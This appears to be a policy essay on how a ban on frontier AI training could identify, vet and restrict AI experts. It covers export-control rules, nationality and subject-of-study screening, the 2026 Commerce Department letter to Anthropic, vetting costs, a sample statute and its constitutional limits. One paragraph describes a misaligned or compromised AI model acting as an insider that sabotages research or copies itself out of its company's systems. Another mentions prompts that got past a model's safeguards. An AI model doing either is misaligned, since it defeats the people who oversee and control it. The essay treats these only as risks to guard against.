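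A drafter can instead distinguish users by what else they control.

| User | What the system adds | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a public model | Help with restricted research, if the provider allows it | The provider refuses such requests and keeps logs |
| Employee with an unreleased research system | Access to methods outside her own job | Vetting, with a record of her queries |
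| Person directing many agents on a large cluster | The output of a research team | Licence |
| Custodian of the system's weights | The chance to take the whole capability abroad | Strictest vetting, and restrictions after leaving |

Existing schemes are most likely to misgrade employees who have access to an unreleased AI system. A company may divide a secret method among several teams and then train an internal model on everyone's code and documents. A junior employee could then ask the model about work that no colleague would be allowed to show her. Dividing the method protects it only as far as the company limits what each person can learn from the model, so her grade should depend on what she can learn from it as well as on her own duties.

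The regime would regulate the requests customers make to public models, without putting the customers on the list. MIRI's Article VIII defines Restricted Research by its subject, so a state could apply it whether a person or an AI system did the work. The provider already sees each request and could refuse to help with, say, a more efficient training algorithm. The provider would sometimes refuse a harmless request, and a determined user could break a forbidden project into ordinary-looking questions. But a customer who wanted to test the results at scale would need chips, so officials could compare providers' logs with the records of people who can start very large runs.

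The research system itself may also act against the company. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model as an insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, though version 0.1 contains no measures specific to that risk. Because a personnel list cannot cover a model, the controls would have to apply to the machines it runs on, the code it may execute and the people who can change either.

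The Task Force designed SL5 mainly for a company close to automating its research. But companies will probably reach that point before SL5 is in place, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology. For some years, then, people with ordinary corporate vetting may be looking after systems that can do much of a research team's work.

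The rule would be hardest to apply to a system whose developer published its weights. No provider could refuse or log requests, and vetting the people who guard the weights would be pointless. Anyone with enough chips could run the system, including a small group with no past jobs, conference appearances or former colleagues linking it to AI. If someone released a model that could do frontier research unaided, officials would have to find such a group through its chips, because its members would have no experience training models that would put them on a list.

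## Covering people by nationality or field of study

Members of a group with no history in AI can still be classified by nationality, and most of them by field of study. Governments often use both to decide who may see sensitive technology, because both are easy to check. American employers must examine proof of identity and work authorisation for everyone they hire, and British universities give each course a subject code. An official can use these records without understanding machine learning, and before the person has done anything worth regulating. But neither record shows whether someone can train a model, and nationality is less clear-cut than a passport suggests.

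### The deemed-export rule

The American deemed-export rule is an example of a control based on nationality. The regulation, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers releases of technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. It treats each release as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, guidance from before 2013, explains how a company determines whether it needs a licence to share technology with someone. The company first checks whether the person counts as foreign, which excludes US citizens, green-card holders, and people with refugee or asylum status. It then checks whether sending the same technology to the person's country would require a licence. A company may therefore need a licence for a Chinese engineer but not for a German engineer working with the same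 technology.

A person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence decides which country counts. An Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain counts as British, even while visiting a German factory. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. Past employers matter little. Under the usual rules for India, a company can hire an Indian engineer who once worked for a blacklisted organisation. But if the engineer is on sabbatical from that organisation, the company needs a licence to share even uncontrolled proprietary technology with them.

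Other American rules would classify the same person differently. *Key Definitions*, a Boston College compliance page, explains that the arms-export regulations (ITAR) count every country where a person holds or has ever held citizenship. An engineer who was born an Iranian citizen, later became a Canadian one, and now works in California on a temporary visa would have both Iran and Canada counted.

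| Rule | How it classifies her |
|---|---|
| Deemed exports of civilian technology | A foreign person, treated as Canadian |
| ITAR | A foreign person, treated as both Iranian and Canadian |
| The October 2022 rule on Chinese chip-making | A "U.S. person", for as long as she is in the United States |
| The June 2026 letter to Anthropic | A foreign person, whatever her country |

A drafter who wrote "foreign national" without a definition would leave officials to choose among these answers.

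The deemed-export rule also exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A Chinese doctoral student in California who invents a better optimiser and plans to publish it in a journal needs no licence to discuss it. The exemption suits a law meant to protect secrets, but a ban on advancing AI would have to cover the student's work.

Licensing people one at a time is slow. According to Just Security, each deemed-export application covers one person and includes a résumé. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025, in an average of 62 days. At that speed, a company whose 300 foreign researchers each needed a licence would lose about 51 person-years of controlled work. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (US-China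 Business Council, 2026) reports that 35% of the companies surveyed cited delays in deemed-export licences, though the council represents companies that trade with China and want faster approvals.

The Commerce Department's inspector general reviewed 76 of the 17,801 licences approved for exports to China over five years and found none that broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If the sample was random, probably fewer than 4% of the approved licences broke the regulations. The inspector general did not assess whether the regulations cover the right people.

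### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied a nationality-based restriction to a whole AI model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company, threatening civil and criminal penalties. His letter required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

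That wording covered roughly 96% of the world's population, everyone except American citizens, permanent residents and a few protected groups. Anthropic confirmed that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that this included its own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An employer can easily check a job applicant's passport, but an online customer may have given only an email address and a payment card. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that many people use a model indirectly. A company may have built it into internal tools or automated agents that foreign staff and contractors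 use, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of those workers too.

Nationality was also a poor match for the stated danger. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The company says weaker public models found the same vulnerabilities, though it had reason to play down the problem. If the government was right about the danger, an American criminal could have used those prompts as easily as a foreign spy. The order also locked out British and Canadian programmers whom nobody suspected.

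Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person "without precedent". The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a user "receives" a model by reading its replies, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. The government might answer that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the replies. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulation excludes object code, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

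The essay accepts that the law probably covers employees who work directly with model weights. Existing export law would therefore give a personnel control regime a firmer basis for controlling a laboratory's foreign staff than for controlling its customers, but no basis for controlling its American staff.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what criteria he had used and whether other models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June Legion, an American maker of tools for lawyers, sued the US over losing access to Anthropic's Fable model. Its software developers include Canadians working from Canada (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

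The government then replaced the nationality rule with a list of organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, that removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the entities named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could now use the model, but one at an unlisted company still could not. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

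Officials did not give up the power they had claimed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) also reports his remark that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. The remote-access rule of November 2026 instead classifies customers by where their company is headquartered, so nobody has to check an engineer's passport.

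### Controls on a state's own citizens

A ban would also need to stop a country's own experts from helping foreign projects, and the United States has tried this with chip-making. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced that "U.S. persons" would need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. The term covered American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. The rule used technical thresholds to define the chips, which included logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre processes or smaller, and memory chips with 128 or more layers. Any U.S. person who shipped parts to a plant that made such chips, or serviced its machines, needed a licence, whatever their skill.

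On the same date, BIS and other agencies excluded some disclosures from the deemed-export rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that American companies did not need a licence to share controlled chip technology with Chinese nationals in the United States. A Chinese engineer could therefore keep learning about the technology in California, even though an American engineer doing similar work in Shanghai might have to stop. Officials were trying to limit what Chinese factories could do, so the location of the work mattered more than the worker's nationality.

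Companies acted on the broadest reading of "support". The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China until it had studied the rule. American suppliers pulled staff out of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, and the Chinese equipment maker Naura reportedly told its American engineers to stop development work. The *Wall Street Journal* found at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and many of them did not know whether they could keep their jobs.

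BIS narrowed the rule in two steps. On 28 October it published guidance explaining that clerical and administrative work, such as preparing financial documents, did not require a licence. A year later it exempted Americans working for companies headquartered in the United States or listed partner countries, as long as a Chinese company did not hold a majority stake. Americans at ASML could then resume work that was still restricted for Americans at Naura. After these changes, coverage depended on a person's status, employer and activities.

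People can also change their citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule took effect, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed his nationality as Chinese. A drafter can close this gap by covering people for some years after they give up citizenship, if they did covered work beforehand. This would still be difficult to enforce against someone who never returns.

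This kind of rule suits a ban on AI training better than a list of foreigners does. The drafter could forbid citizens and residents to help anyone, anywhere, carry out a training run above the limit, without deciding in advance who is an expert. Stopping experts at the border would still require a list. The October 2022 episode also shows the problem with publishing the definition of "support" three weeks after the prohibition. An AI regime should specify from the start whether giving a public lecture, reviewing a paper or answering a former colleague's question counts as support.

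### Lists of sensitive subjects

Field-of-study rules restrict what someone may learn. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, requires many foreign postgraduate students to get a certificate before they apply for a visa. It has covered visiting researchers since 2021. Universities match each course or project to a subject code, and the codes for research degrees include computer science and artificial intelligence. The applicant then submits a research proposal and details of earlier study, work, funding, publications and referees. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other partner countries are exempt.

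Under this scheme, subject code and nationality determine only who has to apply, and officials then assess each applicant. The *Guardian* reported that the Foreign Office turned away 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. The scheme expanded over the same period to cover researchers and military technology beyond weapons of mass destruction, so the increase does not show that applicants became more dangerous.

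The United Nations has used subject lists without any individual review. Security Council resolution 2270, adopted in March 2016, requires states to prevent specialised teaching of North Korean nationals in subjects that could help the country's nuclear or missile programmes, including advanced physics, advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences, and nuclear engineering. A second resolution that November added fields such as advanced materials science and electrical engineering. Machine learning probably falls under "related computer sciences", but the resolutions do not define "advanced". This vagueness does little harm because few North Koreans study abroad. The same wording applied to China would affect many of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

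The Netherlands tried a similar approach with Iranians and lost in court. A 2006 resolution had called on states to prevent specialised teaching that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work. In 2008 the Dutch government barred Iranian nationals without an exemption from nine master's courses and several nuclear sites. A court in The Hague ruled in 2010 that this was unlawful discrimination. An appeal court agreed in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in December 2012. The resolution had left states to choose their methods, and the government had not adequately justified singling people out by nationality. A European government that wanted to bar Chinese nationals from machine-learning courses would also have to justify singling them out, and the possibility that they might go home applies equally to every other foreign student.

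A subject code is also a weak guide to who will end up training models, since AI companies recruit physicists too. In an invented example, a university has 100 doctoral students in AI, of whom 20 will work on large-scale training, and 300 in physics and mathematics, of whom six will. A rule covering only AI has a recall of 77% and a precision of 20%. Adding the other subjects raises recall to 100% but cuts precision to 6.5%, and the university must review four times as many students. The six physics and mathematics students would be hard to identify at enrolment, since they may not yet know that they will change fields.

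### How many leading researchers a passport would cover

Just Security cites a CSET estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans with foreign degrees, so 70% is close to an upper limit on the share who are foreign nationals. A rule that covered only foreign nationals would therefore miss at least three in ten leading researchers. If half of the 70% were citizens or permanent residents, the deemed-export definition would cover 35%. Nobody has published the real share, and it probably varies widely between companies.

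MacroPolo's survey of authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference found that 38% of top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who had earned it in the United States. (Just Security reports the 38% as a share of all authors at the 2024 conference, which appears to be a mistake.) MacroPolo used the country of the first degree as a stand-in for origin, so its data don't show how many of these people still hold Chinese passports. If half of them were Chinese nationals without green cards, a rule aimed at Chinese nationals would cover 19% of top researchers at American institutions.

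American companies could dismiss foreign researchers in a week, but many would then go home or to a third country, taking what they know. Dismissing them would protect any secrets they had not yet seen, but it would defeat the aim of keeping expertise inside the countries that had agreed to the ban.

### Does nationality predict risk?

The case for nationality screening rests on what a foreign government can demand of its citizens. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the Energy Secretary in June to curb Chinese nationals' access to American national laboratories, and have introduced a bill to limit it. They cited more than 5,000 visits in the 2025 fiscal year and China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work. On this view, even an honest researcher is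 a risk, because Chinese officials could threaten her family or her right to travel. China's reported curbs on travel by the families of AI experts make this worry more plausible.

Nationality is also easier to check than personal contacts. A trained agent can lie about whom he meets, but unless he has a stolen identity, he will find it harder to hide his citizenship from an employer who checks his papers.

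Just Security replies that an individual's contacts and conduct should decide the outcome. Its "substantive contacts" review comes from an ITAR provision that permits certain transfers if the organisation screens employees for such contacts. The United States already accepts this test in its arms rules, which are generally stricter than its civilian ones. Graded vetting of sensitive posts could extend the test to citizens.

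Reviewing people's contacts can be more precise than barring them by nationality, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2,000 nationals of one country work at American AI companies and ten would pass on secrets. Barring all 2,000 would catch the ten, a precision of 0.5%. A contacts review that flagged half of the ten and 5% of the others would flag about 105 people, a precision of nearly 5%, but it would miss five who would pass on secrets. Someone who thinks a single leak would be catastrophic may still prefer the bar, so the choice depends partly on how much harm one person could do.

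Neither side has published data on how well its test works. Contacts and nationality also overlap, because the ITAR test counts continuing contact with a country's nationals. A naturalised American who phones her parents in Shanghai every week could fail the ITAR test, while a colleague with money troubles but no family abroad would pass. Reviewers would need to ask whether a tie gives a foreign state leverage over the person, which takes longer than checking nationality.

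People with no foreign citizenship can be targets too. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's board opened an investigation in November into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted its chief executive, an American citizen. Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns* notes that no finding has established that he knowingly assisted Chinese intelligence or that company secrets were compromised, and China calls the accusations groundless. The case may come to nothing, but a nationality screen would not have flagged him for investigation.

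An international ban has to make a government responsible for each expert, usually based on citizenship or residence. Using nationality this way requires no judgement about loyalty. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a researcher's home state might oversee her interviews. If she is a Chinese citizen with an American green card who works in London, three governments could claim that role, or each could leave it to the others. The agreement could make the state where she lives responsible and require it to notify the other two when she moves.

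## Writing and testing the rule

Even if every criterion is flawed, a drafter can combine them. Joining two criteria with "or" covers more of the people the regime is meant to cover, while joining them with "and" burdens fewer other people. The size of these effects depends on how many people the regime is meant to cover and how much the criteria overlap. Nobody knows either figure, so the counts below are illustrative unless they come with a source.

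### What a list costs

Suppose that 1,000 people have skills or secrets that would materially help a forbidden project. If all of them were on a list of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies, they would make up 20% of it. They would make up at most 1.4% of a list of the 70,000 conference attendees, and at most 0.0125%, or one person in 8,000, of a list of the 8 million Hugging Face users.

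Officials would also have to check the people on the list. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most background investigations for the American government. For the year that began on 1 October 2026, it charges civilian agencies $455 for the investigation behind a secret clearance and $5,890 for the one behind a top-secret clearance (DCSA 2025). Continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking a person's records, costs $83.40 a year.

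| People on the list | Highest possible precision | Secret-level check | Top-secret check | Continuous vetting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | $2.3 million | $29 million | $0.4 million |
| 70,000 | 1.4% | $32 million | $412 million | $5.8 million |
| 8 million | 0.0125% | $3.6 billion | $47 billion | $667 million |

A government could easily afford to vet everyone on the shortest list, but the longest would contain about twice as many people as the roughly 4 million who hold American clearances. Vetting AI researchers would probably cost more than vetting the average applicant, because more of their cases would need inquiries abroad, for which DCSA adds $990. These prices also exclude the decision on whether to grant clearance. When DCSA makes that decision too, as it does for the Pentagon, a top-secret case costs $6,240.

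The time that clearances take is a bigger problem than their cost. In 2004, Congress set a target of deciding 90% of clearances within an average of 60 days, but a top-secret case took about eight months in early 2025. If 5,000 people had to stop work for eight months, more than 3,300 person-years of work would be lost. Under a ban, the loss would fall mainly on people who maintain existing AI services or study safety, since frontier training would have stopped anyway. They should be able to keep working under supervision while officials vet them.

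Suppose criterion A covers 3,000 people, 800 of whom matter, and criterion B covers 6,000 people, 700 of whom matter. About 1,500 people meet both criteria, and 600 of them matter.

| Rule | People covered | Of whom matter | Recall | Precision | Top-secret checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3,000 | 800 | 80% | 27% | $17.7 million |
| B alone | 6,000 | 700 | 70% | 12% | $35.3 million |
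| A or B | 7,500 | 900 | 90% | 12% | $44.2 million |
| A and B | 1,500 | 600 | 60% | 40% | $8.8 million |

"A or B" has the best recall, but only 100 of the 4,500 people it adds to A's list matter, or about 2%. Top-secret checks on all 4,500 would cost about $265,000 for each useful addition. "A and B" halves A's list, but 200 of the 1,500 people it removes matter.

The regime could use different rules for different purposes, giving a secret-level check to everyone who meets either criterion and reserving top-secret checks for people who meet both. That would cost $11.6 million instead of $44.2 million, but cost is a weak reason for tiers, since even the larger sum would buy only about 1,400 H100 chips. A better reason is that "A or B" covers 6,600 people who do not matter, and tiers would spare most of them the heaviest restrictions.

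### A sample definition

The following definition puts light duties on a wide group and heavy ones on a narrow group. The authority, a domestic agency, would publish a schedule of past training runs. "Protected" weights and methods are those their developers have not published.

> 1. *Everyone.* Nobody may knowingly carry out, or help with, a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
> 2. *Vetted persons.* The authority vets anyone who can copy protected weights or can start 10²⁴ FLOP of computation within three months without another person's approval. Vetting ends when the access ends.
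> 3. *Registered persons.* Anyone who, within the past five years, spent at least three months on the design, training code, data selection or cluster operation of a scheduled run must register, report new jobs and attend one interview a year.
> 4. *Restricted persons.* Anyone who, within the past five years, had authority to change or stop a scheduled run, or worked with a protected training method, must also register. Such a person needs permission to work for, or train, a developer outside the agreement. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the person may go ahead.
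> 5. *Exemptions.* Nationality, field of study, publications, employer and use of a public model are never enough to make someone a covered person. Publishing information, or teaching a course that anyone may join, does not count as helping or training a developer.
> 6. *Notice and appeal.* No duty under clauses 2 to 4 begins until the authority has sent the person her entry and the evidence for it. She may appeal to an independent tribunal, which must decide within 60 days. An appeal suspends every duty except the need for permission. The authority must prove its case, but doubts about access to weights or computation count against the person.
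> 7. *Removal.* An entry lapses five years after the work that caused it. The authority may extend a restriction by two years at a time if it proves that a protected method the person knows is still secret. It must delete lapsed entries and may not share the list for any other purpose.
> 8. *Expiry.* This law ends after three years unless the legislature renews it after receiving an independent report on whom the list wrongly included or missed.

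Clause 1 applies to everyone, so it works even where the list is wrong. An expert officials never found still breaks the law by helping with a forbidden run. The word "knowingly" protects a landlord or an electrician who didn't know what the customer was doing.

The other clauses use each criterion only where it is reliable. Employers would certify who worked on each scheduled run, but having been on a payroll would not be enough to bring someone under the rule. Officials would use papers as leads. Nationality would not decide coverage.

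Clause 5 lists weak evidence instead of exempting kinds of people. Exempting safety researchers, though popular, would require officials to judge whose work qualifies, since anyone can call his work safety research. The clause also limits how far the regime can grow, a concern Guha, Lawrence and colleagues raise in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They compare calls to license AI with the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when some people wanted to restrict access to scientific know-how. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The comparison is a good argument against listing the 8 million Hugging Face users, but a weaker one against listing people who have already trained frontier models.

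The notice rule follows from a 1957 Supreme Court case. Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police, and the Court reversed a woman's conviction for failing to register because she had not known of the duty. Under clause 6, an AI researcher could not commit that kind of offence without knowing of the duty. The drawbacks are that the regime gives up self-declaration, on which Scher's verification proposal partly relies, and that people whom officials cannot find have no duties beyond clause 1.

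Under clauses 3 and 4, the government should have to prove its case, because these clauses limit what a private person may do with her own skill. Officials in the nuclear Human Reliability Program instead resolve every doubt against the individual. That is reasonable for a post guarding warheads or model weights, because nobody has a right to such a post.

American law on the timing of hearings also shaped the clause. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts would treat licences for AI models and the classification of AI research. It cites a 1971 ruling that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he was likely to be liable. But courts have let officials act first when delay would endanger the public, for example by seizing diseased food. A restricted person could be on a plane within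 hours, so the clause requires permission from the moment of notice, and a tribunal hearing follows quickly.

Some evidence will be classified. In 2004 an appeals court upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' American certificates, although the government had not shown them the classified evidence against them. The court doubted that foreigners living abroad could claim due process. Citizens and residents would have a stronger claim, so the tribunal should appoint a lawyer with a clearance to read that evidence and challenge it for them.

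Mark and Scher recommend that licences for AI models lapse unless the holder renews them, because an indefinite licence gives a company an indefinite entitlement. Entries on a list of people should also lapse, as they do under clause 7, so that nobody stays restricted because officials forgot about them. The two-year extensions deal with methods that stay secret because the ban stops anyone from publishing them.

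Clause 8 sets a three-year limit, shorter than the five years that the Department of Energy gave its nuclear personnel rules, because a first attempt will probably contain mistakes. Australia had to correct its list of restricted defence jobs within three months. Scher and colleagues expect a halt that could last decades, so the legislature might have to renew the law many times.

For the report on renewal, inspectors could measure precision by sampling the list. Recall is harder to measure, but they could borrow a method biologists use to count fish. In the example above, criterion B found 700 people who matter, and criterion A had also found 600 of them, or 86%. If the criteria were independent, A would have found about 86% of everyone who matters. Since A found 800, the total would be about 933. The two criteria together found 900, so the inspectors would estimate that they had missed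 about 33 people. They actually missed 100, because people who are easy to find in one way are usually easy to find in another. Inspectors should therefore treat the estimated total as a minimum.

### Five people

Applying the definition to invented people reveals faults that are hard to see in the text.

| Person | Vetted | Registered | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training lead, now at a start-up | No | Yes | Yes |
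| Student with three computer-vision papers | No | No | No |
| Cluster technician | No | Yes, because of loose wording | No |
| Pseudonymous open-source contributor | No | No | No |
| Safety researcher with access to weights | Yes | No | No |

The pre-training lead held that role on a scheduled run until two years ago and now writes software for hospitals. Her start-up has no large cluster, so she needs no vetting. She may keep her job without permission because the company is inside the agreement. But if a company from a non-member state bought the start-up, she would be working for a developer outside the agreement without having changed jobs. Clause 4 should therefore say that a company counts as inside or outside the agreement according to who controls it, and should give existing staff time to apply for permission after a sale. Her entry would lapse in three years, though she might still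 know how to rescue a failing run.

The student's papers are about recognising objects in photographs. A search of conference papers might turn up her name, but an official would read the titles and abstracts and close the file. The sample definition would cover her only if she did something more, such as an internship on a scheduled run. A 12-week internship would fall just short of the three-month threshold, while a 14-week one would put her on the register for five years. Any threshold produces cases like this, which is one reason to keep the duties of registered persons light.

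The cluster technician replaces faulty machines and has no account on any of them. She has done this for a year in a building where a company trained a scheduled model, so clause 3 covers her if "cluster operation" includes repairs. Clause 3 should not cover her, because she has never decided anything about a run. It would be better to replace "cluster operation" with "deciding how to schedule, restart or recover a run". Clause 2 leaves her out because she cannot copy weights through an account, but she could walk out with a disk or tamper with an inspector's camera. Clause 2 should also cover anyone allowed to enter such a building without an escort.

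The open-source contributor publishes training methods under a pseudonym. One of them cuts the computation needed for small models by a third. He has never worked for an AI company, and the authority cannot send a notice to a pseudonym. It could ask a court to order the website to identify him, but American law protects anonymous speech, and he has broken no law. The definition misses him, though he may well be one of the 1,000 who matter. The regime could still reach him if he organised volunteers to train a large model on pooled chips, because he would break clause 1 as soon as the run passed the limit. Officials would be more likely to notice the chips than him.

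The safety researcher studies a model's internal workings to find out whether it deceives its users, and she can copy its weights. The regime vets her while she has that access and releases her when she gives it up, unless she has also worked with a protected training method. Her company could spare her the vetting by letting her run experiments on the weights without being able to export them, which would also be safer.

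Rules that are too strict with safety researchers could prolong the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of solving its problems over several years. Vetting delays or travel rules that drove safety researchers into other work would slow that progress.

### The examination that nobody needed

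Licensing might be a simpler way to identify experts than a schedule of training runs. Doctors and structural engineers qualify by passing exams, and their licensing boards keep records of them. The United States tried licensing software engineers, whose field is close to machine learning in its methods and people.

Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). In 2006 the state stopped letting candidates qualify through experience alone. Until a software examination existed, candidates had to take one in another discipline. Four organisations, including the Texas licensing board, developed the new examination. In 2007 they began promoting licences for software engineers, and candidates first sat the examination in 2013.

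NCEES, the national council that writes engineering examinations, counted only 81 candidates over the first five sittings of the software engineering examination, in a country with more than a million software developers. The council's rules require a review when an examination has fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. In April 2017 software engineering had 15, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering, according to NSPE. The council's board voted in February 2018 to drop the examination after the April 2019 sitting.

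The entry requirements were part of the problem. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association that helped develop the examination, says that candidates first had to pass a general test of engineering fundamentals, for which many competent software engineers had no preparation. The council's director of examination services told NSPE that candidates were hard to attract when state boards did not regulate the profession. Most states let engineers who work for a company practise without a licence, so a programmer gained little by passing.

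In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers as premature and questioned whether the field yet had an agreed body of knowledge. The low turnout for the licensing exam doesn't prove the association right, since few people sit an optional exam for a licence they don't need.

An AI regime could make the licence compulsory, but unlike candidates for an engineering licence, people who would lose the right to work abroad by passing would have good reason to fail. An examination might help decide who may run a large cluster, because those applicants want the job, but it could not identify the people whose movements a government wants to control. The examiners would also need frontier experts to rewrite the questions every year.

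### Vagueness

American courts will not enforce a criminal law if people of "common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court ruled in 1926. Such a law gives no fair warning and lets officials decide case by case whom to punish. Judges are stricter when a law affects speech, and more lenient when it punishes only people who knew what they were doing or when people can ask an agency for a ruling in advance.

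An American statute that copied the phrase "adjacent areas" from MIRI's draft and attached prison sentences would be easy to challenge as vague. The words "significantly" and "dramatically", which the draft uses to define restricted improvements in training methods, are almost as vague. The draft partly addresses this by letting researchers ask the Research Controls division where the boundaries lie. But the division may also change those boundaries, so a domestic law would have to protect anyone who relied on an earlier answer.

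The sample definition relies on events that leave records, such as three months' work on a listed run. Its vaguest words are "help" in clause 1 and "train" in clause 4. For "train", a drafter could borrow from the American law against supporting terrorist groups, which defines training as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that this wording was clear enough as applied to its challengers. Under that definition, an engineer would be training a foreign company by showing it how to recover its failing run, but not by explaining what a neural network is.

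A precise rule can still be too broad. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred members of certain Communist organisations from working in any defence facility, because it covered passive members as well as active ones and harmless posts as well as sensitive ones. A rule that covered every employee of a listed AI company would have the same weakness, although the Constitution protects working for a company less than belonging to a political party.

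Clear rules take time to write. Mark and Scher argue that no existing agency has the power to license AI or classify AI research, so Congress would have to grant it. An agency that puts the same questions to ten or more people, as a registration form would, also needs approval from the White House budget office. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but the stages they list add up to 268, apparently because their total leaves out the final 60-day review.

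One proposal would have Congress exempt AI rules from public comment and most White House review. That makes sense for a threshold that officials may need to change within a week. It is riskier for a list of people, because public comment is how a naval bandsman or a repair technician finds out that the list puts her job in the wrong category.

### When a licence restrains speech

Machine-learning expertise is largely knowledge that people can explain to each other, so restricting experts often means restricting what they say. A "prior restraint", which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, is the hardest kind of speech restriction to justify under American law. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, which ban publication outright, from administrative ones, which require permission first.

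They conclude that classifying AI research would lead to classic prior restraints, which courts presume are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and it failed, even though the documents were about a war in progress. In 1979, a trial judge blocked an article on the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*. But that ruling binds no other court, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information.

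MIRI's Article VIII forbids teaching or publishing Banned Research, so an American law implementing it would face this test. In the *Progressive* case, the government had direct evidence of how destructive the bomb could be. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they advise against blanket bans on research. Their view is more persuasive because they favour restricting dangerous AI.

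Courts accept administrative prior restraints more readily, if the scheme has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The sample definition is designed to include the second and fourth, through the 30-day limit and the burden of proof in clause 6, but it would need two additions. Clause 4 requires permission but gives no grounds for refusing it, so the authority could refuse anyone. The clause should allow a refusal only if the authority shows that the particular job would probably help a run above the limit. The law should also let the applicant take the tribunal's decision to an ordinary court.

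The strongest precedent for defenders of tighter controls is *Holder*, in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations on the terrorist list, without having to show that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think this could help to justify rules against speculative future harms, especially the spread of biological weapons, though some courts may find loss of control over AI too abstract. But the Court limited its ruling to help given in coordination with listed foreign terrorist groups, which would not include a language-model start-up in a neutral country. It did not approve restrictions on independent speech.

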